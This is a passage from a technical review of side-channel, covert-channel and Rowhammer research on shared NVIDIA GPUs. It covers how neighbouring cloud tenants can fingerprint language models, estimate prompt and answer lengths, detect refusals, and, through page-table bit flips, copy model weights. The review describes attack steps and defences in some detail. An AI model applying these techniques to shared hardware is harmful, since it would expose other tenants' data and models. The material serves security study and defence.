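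Partitioning also blocks some attacks on other parts of the chip. Earlier researchers had passed data between programs through the wiring that connects neighbouring compute units. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports that this cannot work across partitions, because MIG assigns each large group of compute units to a single partition. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues built channels through a GPU's video and image engines, but their programs shared the card under Multi-Process Service, an NVIDIA feature that divides a GPU only in software. MIG gives each partition its own video and image engines.

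### The translation buffer that Ampere partitions share

Because NVIDIA's list of the components that MIG divides omits translation buffers, Zhang and colleagues tested these buffers on the A30 and A100, two cards from Ampere, the first generation with MIG. NVIDIA publishes no description of the buffers, so the researchers changed page-table entries in GPU memory while a program was running and checked whether the GPU still used the old translation. If it did, the translation was still in a buffer. They repeated the tests with MIG on and found that the last-level buffer was the same size as before and that programs in one partition could push out another partition's entries.

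A memory read took fewer than 850 clock cycles when its address translation was in a buffer, and usually more than 1,250 when the GPU had to search the page tables. The researchers used this difference to build a covert channel. The last-level buffer has two halves, each with a small overflow area for entries it has just discarded. The receiver keeps reading its own pages in a pattern that leaves their translations in the two overflow areas. The sender clears one area to send a 0 and the other to send a 1, and the receiver identifies the bit by seeing which of its reads slow down.

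The channel between two partitions of an A30 carried 31.47 kilobits per second with an error rate of 0.21%, and 18.04 kilobits per second with no errors.

The researchers also tried the channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG partitions. They opened several accounts and got three of them onto one A100, so they controlled every tenant in the test. The rate was almost the same, at 31.36 kilobits per second, and did not change while the third tenant trained an image classifier in the other half of the card. It fell to 25.42 kilobits per second when a training program ran in the sender's partition, because the sender had to take turns with it.

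At the laboratory rate, sending the 28 gigabytes of weights from the earlier example would take about 82 days, while sending a 1,000-character prompt would take a quarter of a second. Prompts are therefore far more exposed than weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might hide the malicious sender in a machine-learning framework, the software library that developers use to build and run models.

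Without a cooperating sender, the buffer reveals much less. The level above it covers 64 gigabytes of addresses, and no partition on these cards has more than 40 gigabytes of memory, so a program that has finished loading almost never needs the shared level. The researchers therefore recorded the first 30 seconds of a neighbour's training run and tried to identify which of six frameworks it was using. They identified it correctly every time, even when they changed the model and the training data. Many cloud customers use ready-made software packages from their provider, so the framework may reveal the package, but an attacker learns nothing about the weights this way.

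Zhang and colleagues also built a defence for existing cards. A program occupies the smallest partition, monitors the shared buffer, and floods it with requests when it detects unusual activity. This disrupted the covert channel without slowing another tenant's training. But the provider can't rent out that partition, and the constant monitoring uses extra power.

The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket, but the researchers had heard nothing more by the time they published. Gu and colleagues cite NVIDIA's white paper for the claim that Hopper cards mitigate the problem, but report no test of their own.

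### Memory barriers on Hopper

Gu and colleagues reported a different leak on Hopper at USENIX Security 2026. It involves memory barriers, instructions that make a program complete its earlier reads and writes before starting later ones. A GPU runs thousands of threads (parallel strands of one program), and without barriers one thread might read a value before another has finished writing it. A barrier can apply to a small block of threads, the whole GPU, or the whole system including main memory.

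The researchers discovered the leak with NVIDIA's profiler, which counts hardware events. In one partition they ran a program that only counted in a loop. The profiler recorded about 2,000 requests to the level-2 cache while the neighbouring partition was idle, and about 43,000 while a program there was launching GPU kernels (functions that the CPU sends to the GPU to run, unrelated to an operating system's kernel). Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers, although the counting program had not issued any.

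To find the cause, Gu and colleagues replaced the neighbour's launches with a program that only issued barriers. The count rose again when the barriers applied to the whole GPU or the whole system, but not when they applied only to a block of threads. They concluded that each kernel launch makes the driver issue a GPU-wide or system-wide barrier, which the GPU carries out in the cache of every partition. NVIDIA does not document this behaviour, so the explanation is inferred from measurements, but it fits the results well.

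Cloud tenants usually cannot use the profiler, so the attacker times memory reads instead. A barrier slightly delays reads from the level-2 cache. Ordinary reads took about 0.6% longer on average while a neighbour was launching kernels, but individual timings varied too much to be useful. The researchers then found an undocumented read instruction that seems to enforce stricter ordering. Its reads were consistently slower by about 0.7%, or roughly ten clock cycles. The attacker issues many of these reads at once, all to their own data, and times them repeatedly.

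In the covert channel, the sender launches GPU kernels to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0. Gu and colleagues reported its capacity, which allows for errors:

capacity = raw rate × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Here e is the share of bits that arrive wrong. The capacity equals the raw rate when there are no errors and falls to zero when half the bits are wrong, because the receiver can then do no better than guess. At its peak of 1.57 kilobits per second, the channel would take about four and a half years to send the 28 gigabytes of weights. The channel is more useful as a side channel, because ordinary AI programs constantly launch GPU kernels and so produce the signal without any malicious software.

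### What kernel launches reveal about a language model

In one test, a single request to GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, caused about 19,000 kernel launches. During prefill, each GPU kernel handles many tokens and runs for relatively long, so the launches are spread out and the attacker's reads slow down only a little. During decode, the model runs a series of short kernels for every new token, so the launches come closer together and the reads slow down more. The attacker's read times therefore rise when the model begins its answer and fall when it finishes.

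Gu and colleagues first used these timings to fingerprint language models. They made 300 three-second recordings of each of 20 models answering a variety of prompts, then trained a classifier to tell the models apart, which reached an F1 score of 94.28%. The models were small, the largest with about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed any that did not fit into the partition.

They then estimated the length of GPT-Neo's answers from how long decode lasted. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the estimate was exactly right 97.4% of the time. Prompt length was harder to estimate because a few extra tokens make little difference to the duration of prefill. The researchers could distinguish prompt lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens, with an accuracy of just over 90%. On Llama 3.2 1B, prefill was so short that they found it very difficult to infer the prompt's length.

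The lengths of the prompt and answer give some idea of the task, as a long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary. In another test, the researchers gave a small mixture-of-experts model 20 prompts of equal length that took different routes through its experts. A classifier trained on recordings of the same 20 prompts identified the prompt with an F1 score of 99%. This shows that an attacker might recognise a prompt they already have, but it does not show that they could read a new one.

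All the length measurements depend on the model handling one request at a time. If it processes several in a batch, the attacker sees the signal drop as each answer finishes but cannot tell which answer belongs to which prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that tenants mostly rent partitions for light use, where a batch size of one is common. That seems reasonable for someone running a private model, but a company with many customers would normally batch their requests.

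Other tenants also interfere with the attack, because the attacker cannot tell one neighbour's barriers from another's. The capacity of the covert channel fell from 1.57 to 0.97 kilobits per second with one additional tenant launching 3,000 GPU kernels per second, and to 0.77 with two. The researchers did not repeat the fingerprinting or the length estimates under these conditions, so it is unclear how well those would work on a busy card.

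The researchers ran the experiments on their own machines, between unprivileged users of one system, so the attack crossed the boundary between partitions but not one between VMs. Putting each user in a VM would probably not remove the delay, because the delay arises inside the GPU and the attack does not require the users to share a CPU.

The attack also worked on an H200, a later Hopper card, and changing the driver version made no difference. On the older A100 and A30, explicit barriers delayed a neighbour's reads, so the covert channel worked. But launching a GPU kernel on those cards did not trigger a barrier, and the side-channel attacks failed. A tenant who moves from an A100 to an H100 to avoid the translation-buffer flaw is exposed to a leak that reveals more about a running language model.

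Tenants can hide their kernel launches by renting a second partition and running a program there that issues barriers at random. Adding the barriers to the main application would avoid the extra rent but slow the application considerably, because barriers delay memory access much more within their own partition than in other partitions. Tenants could also merge many short GPU kernels into a few long ones. Developers sometimes do this anyway to make programs faster, but it takes a lot of work, and many developers depend on closed NVIDIA libraries that use short kernels.

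NVIDIA gave the researchers no details of any fix for Hopper. It told them that its newer Blackwell cards isolate partitions more strongly and so weaken the signal, but Gu and colleagues report no measurements on Blackwell. NVIDIA now advertises MIG with confidential computing on both generations.

### Page migration on Grace Hopper

*PAGE404*, by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, examines the Grace Hopper superchip. Its GPU can read the CPU's main memory directly over a fast link, which is useful when a model's KV cache is too big for GPU memory. These reads are slower than reads from the GPU's own memory, so the driver moves frequently used data into GPU memory. Hardware access counters record how often the GPU reads each 2-megabyte region of main memory. When a count reaches 256, the hardware notifies the driver, which moves the 64-kilobyte page that the GPU read last.

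There are only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and all partitions share them. When a set is full, a newly used region takes over an existing counter, and the old count is lost. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

1. The attacker reads one of their own pages slightly fewer than 256 times.
2. They wait while the neighbour works.
3. They make the remaining reads and check whether the page moves to GPU memory.

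If the page doesn't move, other reads have probably taken over its counter. The researchers first used this as a covert channel, in which the sender either reads enough regions to fill a set or stays idle. The channel carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%. They needed a modified driver to work out how the counters were arranged, but not to run the attack.

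The researchers used the counters as a side channel to distinguish ten small benchmark programs with 94% accuracy, but they had to modify the programs to keep their data in main memory. A program whose data is all in GPU memory does not use the counters, and most language models that fit in GPU memory are set up this way.

Delays in the driver also leak information. The driver handles notifications in a queue with other memory requests, and it may have to wait for another operation to release a lock. On a quiet machine, the attacker can make 20 to 30 further reads before a page moves, and more when a neighbour keeps the driver busy. Using only these delays, Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified 25 sample GPU programs with an F1 score of 93.6%, and the same 20 language models that Gu and colleagues had used with a score of 93.7%.

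They could even identify 25 CPU benchmark programs, with a score of 89.0%, although these programs did not use the GPU. The proposed explanation is that the driver must acquire a lock before it reads a process's memory map. Linux gives each process its own lock, so it isn't obvious why another tenant's process would delay the attacker's pages. The measurements may well be sound, but the cause needs more investigation.

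The researchers also used the driver's delays as a covert channel, which carried 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate but worked in only about half of the runs. They could not control how much the driver slowed down.

One of their tests addresses a common weakness in fingerprinting studies, which usually record the training examples and the victim on the same machine. They trained a classifier on a Grace Hopper machine in CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on one rented from the cloud company Lambda, with a different driver version. The classifier identified the right language model 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This is well below the single-machine scores, but it would still give a useful clue to an attacker who could not record on the victim's server.

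The researchers also estimated the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer processed by Google's Gemma 3 1B, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The 20 prompts were 8 to 18 tokens long and the answers 9 to 128, so the estimate depended mostly on the length of the answer. The test recordings appear to have come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings. The method also looked for a burst of driver activity when the program shut down after answering, which a service that keeps its model loaded between requests would presumably not produce.

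In all these experiments, the tenants ran in containers that shared one driver, not in separate VMs. This setup is realistic for Grace Hopper, for which NVIDIA does not offer vGPU, but it makes the results hard to apply to other cards. Giving each tenant a VM with its own driver would remove the shared queue. Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that similar delays might then appear in the vGPU manager that serves all the VMs, though they could not test this. They also cite another experiment, MIGraine, which found that page faults leaked information between partitions even when each belonged to a separate vGPU.

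NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue, because the information is coarse and because tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not require the attacker and victim to share NVLink. They added that on machines with several Grace Hopper chips, tenants can delay one another in the driver even without a shared connection.

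The researchers' argument about NVLink is more convincing than NVIDIA's, since the leaks come from the counters and the driver. NVIDIA has a stronger case that the leaked information is coarse, because the attacks revealed which program was running and roughly how much text a model had processed, but none of the text. But a neighbour's activity still determined whether and when the attacker's pages moved, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that one client cannot affect another's work.

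The leak may also reveal finer detail. Each counter covers 2 megabytes of memory, but the operating system allocates memory in 64-kilobyte pages, so an attacker's page and a victim's page can share a counter. Nazaraliyev and colleagues outline an attack that would use this to count the victim's reads to within 5%. To prevent such attacks, they recommend that NVIDIA give each partition its own counters, which would require new hardware, and isolate the partitions' work in the driver.

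### Contention on the PCIe bus

MIG's documentation does not list the PCIe bus among the divided components. Miao and colleagues found that partitions share the bus's bandwidth, with no fixed allocation for each. They used the resulting delays to build a covert channel and a side channel between partitions. NVIDIA acknowledged receiving their report in February 2024. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same bus to pass data between VMs with virtualised GPUs, so a VM boundary does not block this kind of channel either.

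How much an attacker can learn from PCIe traffic depends on how much data the victim transfers. According to Gu and colleagues, the published side-channel attacks over PCIe assumed either that the victim was training a model or that the model was too large for GPU memory, so the server had to keep swapping weights in and out. A language model that fits on the GPU transfers little more than token IDs while it answers. Other devices on the bus also add noise.

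That leaves two situations in which a rented language model would be more exposed. The first is when a server starts, because an attacker who could time the copying of the weights might be able to estimate the model's size. The second is when a service moves its KV cache between main memory and the GPU, which creates traffic throughout the day that would grow with the length of customers' conversations. Tenants can avoid most of this exposure by renting a partition with enough memory for both the weights and the cache.

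## Experiments on tenants with separate GPUs in one server

A tenant can rent a whole GPU instead of a partition, usually by passthrough. This removes the channels that depend on sharing a card. Other tenants do not run on the GPU's compute units or leave anything in its caches or translation buffers. They also do not compete for the card's own PCIe connection, as tenants with partitions of the same card do.

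The cards are still in one server, connected through NVLink and through the server's main memory, which all the GPUs use. Some servers also connect several cards through one PCIe switch, and Song and colleagues cite an earlier attack, *Invisible Probe* (2021), that measured congestion on such a switch.

### Links between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. NVLink speeds this up by letting one GPU read and write another's memory without going through main memory.

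The first published attack between GPUs exploited one GPU's ability to read another's memory. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) studied NVIDIA's DGX machines, which are servers with several linked GPUs. They found that each GPU's level-2 cache holds data from that GPU's own memory, even when another GPU requested it. A program on one GPU can therefore carry out Prime+Probe on a second GPU's cache by reading the second GPU's memory. The researchers recovered the pattern of another workload's cache accesses and built a covert channel that carried about 4 megabytes per second.

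At that speed, a cooperating sender could transmit the 28 gigabytes of weights from the earlier example in about two hours. The covert channels between MIG partitions would take months or years. But the attacker must be able to place data in the victim's GPU memory. Users who share an operating system may have that access, but a tenant whose VM has a single passthrough GPU does not, so the attack is more of a concern for shared research machines than for GPUs rented separately.

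In *NVBleed*, Zhang and colleagues examined traffic on the links between the GPUs instead of the caches at either end. They used a DGX-1 with eight P100 cards and a rented Google Cloud machine with eight V100s, and found two sources of information.

The first is contention. An attacker repeatedly sends a fixed amount of data over a link and measures the transfer speed. The speed drops when a victim is using the same link, so a series of measurements gives a rough record of the victim's transfers. Used as a covert channel, this method carried 70.59 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78%. At that speed, sending the example weights would take about 37 days.

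The second source is a set of 14 performance counters for NVLink traffic. Some count only the transfers of the program that reads them, while others count all the traffic on the link. To tell them apart, the researchers sent a steady stream of data between two cards while Blender, a 3D graphics program, rendered five frames on the same machine. Only the counters that cover all traffic showed the rendering, as five bursts, one for each frame. The counters also record the direction of each transfer and can give separate figures for each of a card's links.

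With these counters, the attacker could tell apart 18 scientific and deep-learning programs with 97.8% accuracy. In another test, the attacker identified which of 50 cartoon characters Blender was rendering, with an F1 score of 91.56%. The characters differ in the amount of 3D data the GPUs exchange, so the traffic depended on the victim's data as well as the program. In both tests, the attacker and the victim used different GPUs within one machine or one VM, so the attacks crossed a boundary between processes.

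Zhang and colleagues then tried the character test between two VMs, which they created on one rented Google Cloud machine using KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Each VM had its own GPU, but NVLink still connected the two cards. The contention attack no longer worked because the attacker's VM could not send traffic over the victim's link. But the counters still registered the victim's transfers, and the attacker identified the character with an F1 score of 88.57%. The researchers describe this leak as surprising because the two VMs never exchanged any data.

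The researchers, not Google, divided the GPUs in this test, within a machine they had rented whole. The test is therefore evidence about what NVLink reveals when a provider leaves it connected between customers, not about whether Google ever does so. The cards were also old, and Zhang and colleagues left the A100's version of NVLink for future work, along with NVSwitch, the switch that connects the GPUs in newer servers. None of the experiments measured what the links would reveal about a language model answering requests.

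Zhang and colleagues record no reply from Google or NVIDIA. NVIDIA's earlier driver patch restricts the counters, but a tenant with a VM can avoid it by installing an older driver, as the attackers in *Leaky DNN* did. The large cloud providers allow any driver version. The attack works even if the victim's driver is up to date, because the attacker reads the counters from their own card. An effective restriction would have to be somewhere the tenant cannot replace it, such as in the hypervisor or the GPU. Encrypting the link would hide the data but not the number of bytes.

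NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that, as a rule, tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink. If every provider follows this rule, neither kind of attack can reach another customer. But that depends on how the provider configures the server, and a customer renting one card out of eight cannot easily check. Faster links may also weaken the contention attack, because the attacker has to nearly fill the link. Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that this is getting harder, and give the example of Grace Hopper, where the connection between the processor and GPU carries 900 gigabytes per second. A V100 link carries 25 gigabytes per second. The extra speed would not affect the counters.

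### Two GPUs and one memory controller

A provider can disconnect NVLink, but GPUs still need main memory, where Song and colleagues (November 2026) looked for a signal. They mainly used the workstation mentioned earlier, which has two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs with no NVLink between them. The GPUs have separate IOMMU units but share one memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes to the server's memory chips.

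The attacker reserves a buffer in main memory and has their GPU read it repeatedly. Each value read gives the position of the next, so the GPU cannot start a read until the previous one has finished, and the attacker can time the full round trip. Each round trip takes roughly 850 nanoseconds on an idle machine. It takes longer when the victim's GPU is writing to main memory, because requests from both cards queue at the same controller.

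The delay in the attacker's reads increased with the number of pages the victim touched and levelled off above about 24 megabytes. The measurements did not support the obvious explanation, that the victim was using up the memory's bandwidth. The victim transferred data at a constant 4 gigabytes per second, and only the size of the area it used changed. When it reused a small area, the attacker's reads took about as long as on an idle machine. When it spread the same traffic over a large area, the reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer, and the two cases were perfectly distinguishable (an AUC of 1.000 in five separate runs).

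The likely reason is address translation. If pages are 4 kilobytes, an area of 4 megabytes has 1,024 of them, and the IOMMU's cache can hold most of the translations the victim needs. An area of 256 megabytes has 65,536 pages, too many for the cache, so the IOMMU must keep reading its page tables in main memory. These lookups go through the same controller as the attacker's reads and add to the queue.

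Bandwidth still matters once the area is large enough. Song and colleagues summarise the relationship as

extra delay ≈ k × bandwidth × f(area touched)

where k is a constant and f is close to zero for a small area and levels off for a large one. An additional gigabyte per second delayed the attacker's reads by about 1 nanosecond when the victim used 8 megabytes, and by 3.8 nanoseconds when it used 128. The formula is a fit to the measurements and does not prove that page-table lookups are the cause.

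### Locating the cause

The researchers tested the explanation by changing one part of the setup at a time. The first three rows of the table are from the workstation, and the last two are from a server with two processors, each with its own memory.

| Arrangement | Change in the attacker's read time |
|---|---|
| Victim writes over a large area, IOMMU on (runs before and after the next test) | +70 to +79 ns |
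| The same, IOMMU off | −0.5 ns |
| Victim reads from main memory over a large area instead of writing to it | under 1 ns |
| Victim and attacker use the same memory controller | +336 ns |
| Victim and attacker use different memory controllers | +0.3 ns |

The delay disappeared when Song and colleagues switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it back on, which rules out gradual drift as the cause. The earlier attacks *DevIOus* and *IOTLB-SC* (both 2023) relied on two devices sharing a translation cache, but that cannot explain this delay because the two cards had separate IOMMU units. Switching off the IOMMU may also change other things about a transfer, such as the physical addresses it uses. Song and colleagues suggest a further test that would help separate these effects by keeping the IOMMU on but having it pass addresses through unchanged. They could not repeat the on-off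 test on their other two machines because they did not administer them.

The test with separate controllers is more conclusive. The victim caused no delay at first, but when the researchers moved the attacker to the other processor, the same victim caused a delay of 381 nanoseconds, so it had been active all along. Whatever the exact mechanism, the delay appears only when the two tenants use the same controller.

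A CPU program could also cause the delay once its data no longer fitted in the CPU's cache and it had to use main memory. In the other direction, a CPU program could detect a GPU's transfers with an AUC of 0.93. An attacker might therefore not need to rent a GPU, although nobody has tried the attacks on language models from a CPU program.

Switching off the IOMMU removes the faint timing signal, but a provider could not use this as a defence because it would give tenants direct access to each other's data.

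### What the delay reveals about a language model

The channel is slow when used to send data. A cooperating sender wrote over a large area to send a 1 and paused to send a 0. At 20 bits per second, a random message of 512 bits arrived without errors, and later tests at that speed had error rates of 1% to 2%. At 100 bits per second, about 9% of the bits were wrong. At the slower rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 13 seconds to send, and the 28 gigabytes of weights would take about 355 years.

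Without a cooperating sender, the attacker can measure how long a neighbour's model spends on each answer, because the attacker's reads slow down when the model starts to generate and recover when it stops. The models tested were too big for their GPU, or set up as if they were, so their owners kept some of the weights in main memory and moved them to the GPU as needed (offloading). The 14-billion-parameter example would need offloading on a 24-gigabyte card. Most of the resulting traffic flows towards the GPU and does not cause the slowdown, but the GPU also writes back some intermediate results and KV-cache data, which does.

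Song and colleagues calibrated the relationship between time and answer length on one run of the victim program and tested it on a new one. The Spearman correlation between estimated and true lengths was about 0.99. It was at least 0.95 for each of the five models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 0.996 with SGLang, a different program for serving models. In these tests, the researchers fixed the length of every answer in advance. When answers could end naturally, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. This lower range is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

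The estimates may also be less informative than the correlation suggests. The researchers aimed to show that the timing method could sort answers into short, medium and long better than a simpler measure of how busy the victim was. On most models, it only matched that measure.

They used the same measurement to tell whether a model had refused a request, assuming that refusals are shorter than answers. They scored this by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on refused and answered requests, so guessing scores 0.5. The best result was 0.955, with 44 prompts to the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The 14-billion-parameter version gave 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, and the third failed. Llama-3.1-8B had one usable run out of three, in which the attacker did no better than guessing. Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 prompts meant to provoke a refusal and answered the rest at full length,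 which left nothing to detect.

Detecting a refusal reveals something about the content of a prompt, which few timing attacks on GPUs have done. An attacker who knew that a particular company was using the neighbouring card could learn that someone there had just made a request that the model refused, though not what the request was.

### Where the attack failed

The attack needs a victim that writes to main memory almost continuously. Most companies that serve models to the public would avoid this because offloading weights is slow; the SGLang victim produced about three tokens per second. Song and colleagues argue that sustained writing is common on cheaper shared clusters. They also mention models split across several GPUs and programs that save large checkpoints, but tested neither. They give no figures for how common any of these three cases is.

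A more typical service keeps its weights on the GPU and moves only the KV cache to main memory. The researchers set up such a service with vLLM and LMCache, an add-on that stores the KV cache outside the GPU, and tried four ways of making it leak:

- They sent requests whose KV cache was mostly already stored.
- They sent only new requests, which forced the server to write more.
- They kept 48 requests running at once, so that writing peaked at 8.47 gigabytes per second.
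- They cut the storage area to 256 megabytes, so that the server had to keep replacing what it had written.

The AUC was between 0.495 and 0.497 each time, so the attacker could not even tell whether the model was working. Running four servers at once made no difference.

Song and colleagues suspect that this is because LMCache writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with pauses in between. In a separate test with artificial traffic, a continuous stream of 50 gigabytes per second was easy to detect (an AUC of 0.85), but bursts at the same peak rate were not (0.54). The bursts also carried much less data overall. When both averaged 8 gigabytes per second, steady and bursty traffic had nearly equal scores (0.57 and 0.54). The low average rate may therefore matter more than the pauses, in which case a busier service with the same software could start to leak.

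The researchers estimate that the victim needs to write at an average of about 2 gigabytes per second, but the rate needed depends heavily on the machine. On the workstation, they could detect the activity of a model that wrote less than 1 gigabyte per second. The SGLang model ran on the two-processor server and the vLLM model on a rented machine, so some of the difference between the two kinds of service may also come from the hardware.

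Even with a suitable victim, the attack often failed. Of nine new runs across the three larger models, six produced a usable result. In the other three, the attacker's program could not detect where one answer ended and the next began. The normal read time drifts by hundreds of nanoseconds within a minute, while the workstation victim added only about 6 nanoseconds. The program therefore had to compare each reading with recent ones, and sometimes it merged several answers or split one into many. The correlation of 0.99 applies only to runs without this problem.

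Requests also had to arrive one at a time, with a gap of at least a couple of seconds. With gaps of one second or less, the answers merged. When the model handled two requests at once, the attacker's program found only two periods of activity in a series of sixty requests. These limits exclude most services with more than a few users, so a more plausible target is an internal tool that a handful of employees use occasionally.

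The server's memory also had to be busy already, or the delay was too small to measure. An attacker can create that load, and in one test this raised the number of active periods detected from none to all thirty. But the provider can more easily notice a tenant who constantly keeps the memory busy than one who only takes timings.

Song and colleagues found that the signal crossed all three boundaries they tested: between separate processes, out of a Docker container, and between two users of one Linux system. The best test of each had an AUC of at least 0.955. They ran the attacks on language models only between processes, and they tested nothing between VMs, which providers normally use to rent out whole GPUs.

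VMs under one hypervisor still share the memory controller, and the hypervisor relies on the IOMMU to confine each GPU, so there is no obvious reason for the signal to vanish, though it could well be weaker. Hypervisors often give VMs memory in pages of 2 megabytes instead of 4 kilobytes, so the IOMMU would need far fewer translations for the same amount of memory. The researchers tried larger pages on the workstation and saw no change, but they could not confirm that the IOMMU was using them.

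### Separate controllers and constant footprints

A provider can stop the attack by placing tenants who don't trust each other on different memory controllers. With the attacker and victim on separate processors, the delay fell from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds. The provider has to give each VM a GPU and memory attached to the same processor, and check that the server's wiring matches its documentation.

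The measure reduces how many customers can share a server. If each processor's memory counts as one controller, a server with two processors and eight GPUs can safely hold two such tenants instead of eight. A provider that rents GPUs in groups of four would lose little, but one that rents them singly would have to leave GPUs empty or fill them with the same customer's work. Song and colleagues did not measure these effects. They had not reported the problem to NVIDIA or any cloud provider when they released the paper, so no provider had said whether it would adopt the measure.

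Tenants can apply the other defence themselves, by padding their program's transfers so that it always touches the same amount of memory. The researchers tested this on an artificial program that used either a small or a large area of memory, depending on a secret. An attacker who could retrain on the defended program guessed the secret with a balanced accuracy of 0.96 without padding, 0.70 with padding to 64 megabytes, and 0.47 with padding to 256 megabytes, which is no better than chance. The effect of padding on the speed and energy use of a real service is unknown.

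Dummy transfers hide how much memory a program touches, but the attacks on language models depend on how long the activity lasts. A padded model's transfers would still stop when it finished an answer. To hide the length, the program would have to continue the dummy transfers between requests at a similar rate, using memory bandwidth even when the model is idle. For most tenants, it would be simpler to rent a GPU that can hold the whole model, since the attacks depend on the steady writing that offloading causes.

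## Experiments that flip bits in GPU memory

The attacks described so far revealed a victim's activity but not the victim's data. Rowhammer changes bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing the cells next to them. In 2026, three groups used it to take control of all the memory on an NVIDIA card, and one of them copied a language model's weights.

### Disturbing a row of memory cells

Graphics cards store each bit as electrical charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Reading a bit activates its whole row, and every activation makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak a little charge. The card refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, which normally restores the charge in time. But if a program activates one row thousands of times between refreshes, a neighbouring cell may lose enough charge to change its value. The hardware's access checks don't prevent this because the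 program never accesses that cell.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues measured how many activations it takes to flip a bit in GDDR6, a type of memory common on workstation cards and cheaper cloud cards. The typical figure was about 11,000, roughly the same as for the most vulnerable chips of DDR4, a type of memory that CPUs use.

GPUs are harder to attack than CPUs because each memory access takes about 300 nanoseconds, five times as long as on a CPU, so a single thread cannot activate rows fast enough to flip bits. The memory chips also monitor for rows that a program activates unusually often, and refresh the neighbouring rows early. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (*GPUHammer*, 2025) overcame both obstacles by using many threads at once, and caused the first known bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU. They found eight flips in four banks (separately operated sections of the memory) of one RTX A6000,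 a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

Those few flips were enough to damage a neural network whose weights were on the same card. In the common 16-bit number format, flipping the top bit of the exponent can make a weight 65,536 times larger. The Hacker News (2026) reports a resulting loss of accuracy of up to 80%. The attack corrupted the victim's data but did not reveal any of it.

Hu and colleagues then found a weakness in the chips' defence, which checks only the activations early in each refresh interval. They put the harmful activations near the end of the interval and attacked six banks at once. On 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, this caused an average of 1,032 flips per gigabyte of memory tested, with a range of 233 to 4,051 across cards. The *GPUHammer* code averaged 44 on the same cards.

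### How one bit opens the whole memory

A bit flip in a page table is far more serious than a random flip in another user's data, which is mostly a nuisance. NVIDIA cards store page tables in the same memory chips as user data.

If one bit of the physical address in a page-table entry flips, the entry points to a different page, and the GPU follows it as if the driver had written it. In the format that Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, describe, flipping bit b of an entry moves the address by

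2^(b + 4) bytes

so bit 20 moves it by 16 megabytes and bit 31 by 32 gigabytes. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker's program hammers its own memory to find out which bits flip on this particular card.
2. It requests and releases memory until the driver puts one of the program's page tables on top of such a bit.
3. It hammers the neighbouring rows until an entry in the table changes.
4. It gets the driver to put another of its page tables at the address in the changed entry.

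The program can now edit one of its own page tables as if it were ordinary data. It can write new addresses into the table and then read or change any page in GPU memory, whoever it belongs to.

Most flips are useless for this. Hu and colleagues needed a flip in one of 16 particular bits out of the 128 in each entry. The driver also keeps page tables and user data in separate blocks of 2 megabytes, so the boundary between two blocks had to fall between the hammered rows and the target. Two neighbouring rows are 768 kilobytes apart on average, which gives a minimum of

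16/128 × 768 KB/2 MB ≈ 4.7%

In practice, 9.2% of flips were usable, because many occurred farther from the hammered rows than assumed above. At the average rate of 4.65 flips per hour, an attacker would find a usable one roughly every 2.3 hours. Lin and colleagues had fewer flips to choose from but still needed only about three hours per usable flip.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues flipped a bit one level higher, in a page directory, which stores the locations of the page tables. The changed entry pointed to data that the attacker had written to look like a page table, and the GPU used it as one. They demonstrated this on the RTX 3060, a popular desktop card.

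| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips found | Access to GPU memory | Access to the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | 1,032 per gigabyte on average, 9.2% usable | All, read and write | All main memory, with the IOMMU off |
| Wan and colleagues | RTX 3060 | Over 1,100 | All, read and write | All main memory and root access, with the IOMMU off |
| Lin and colleagues | One RTX A6000 | 34, of which 9 usable | All, read and write | Root access, with the IOMMU on |

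Once they had found a usable bit, Hu and colleagues took an average of 63 seconds to reach main memory, and Lin and colleagues took 17 seconds to gain control of GPU memory.

Both groups attacked other processes under the same operating system. Hu and colleagues attacked a CPU program that held a secret in main memory and printed the secret's address, so the attacker didn't have to search for it. Lin and colleagues also had containers in mind, but describe no test in which the attacker and victim were in separate containers or VMs. The lack of such a test matters little for containers that share an undivided GPU, since they also share the driver and the host's kernel.

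### Copying weights and spoiling answers

Lin and colleagues used their access to copy the weights of language models from four families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) while another process was running them. Each model had 7 or 8 billion parameters and took up about 16 gigabytes, and copying one completely took about a minute and a half. At that speed, copying the 28 gigabytes in the earlier example would take less than three minutes, compared with 82 days through the translation buffer that MIG partitions share.

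The researchers calculated simple statistics for each layer in the copied data, such as the mean and the share of zeros, and compared them with those of known models. They did not run a model from the data. The comparison identified the right family every time but could not tell a customised model from its base. Llama 2 and its chat version both scored 0.99 out of 1 against the base model. This is a limit of the statistics, because the copied data would include any customised weights. To use the weights, a thief would have to work out which bytes belong to which layer, which should be manageable for a published design and harder for a secret one.

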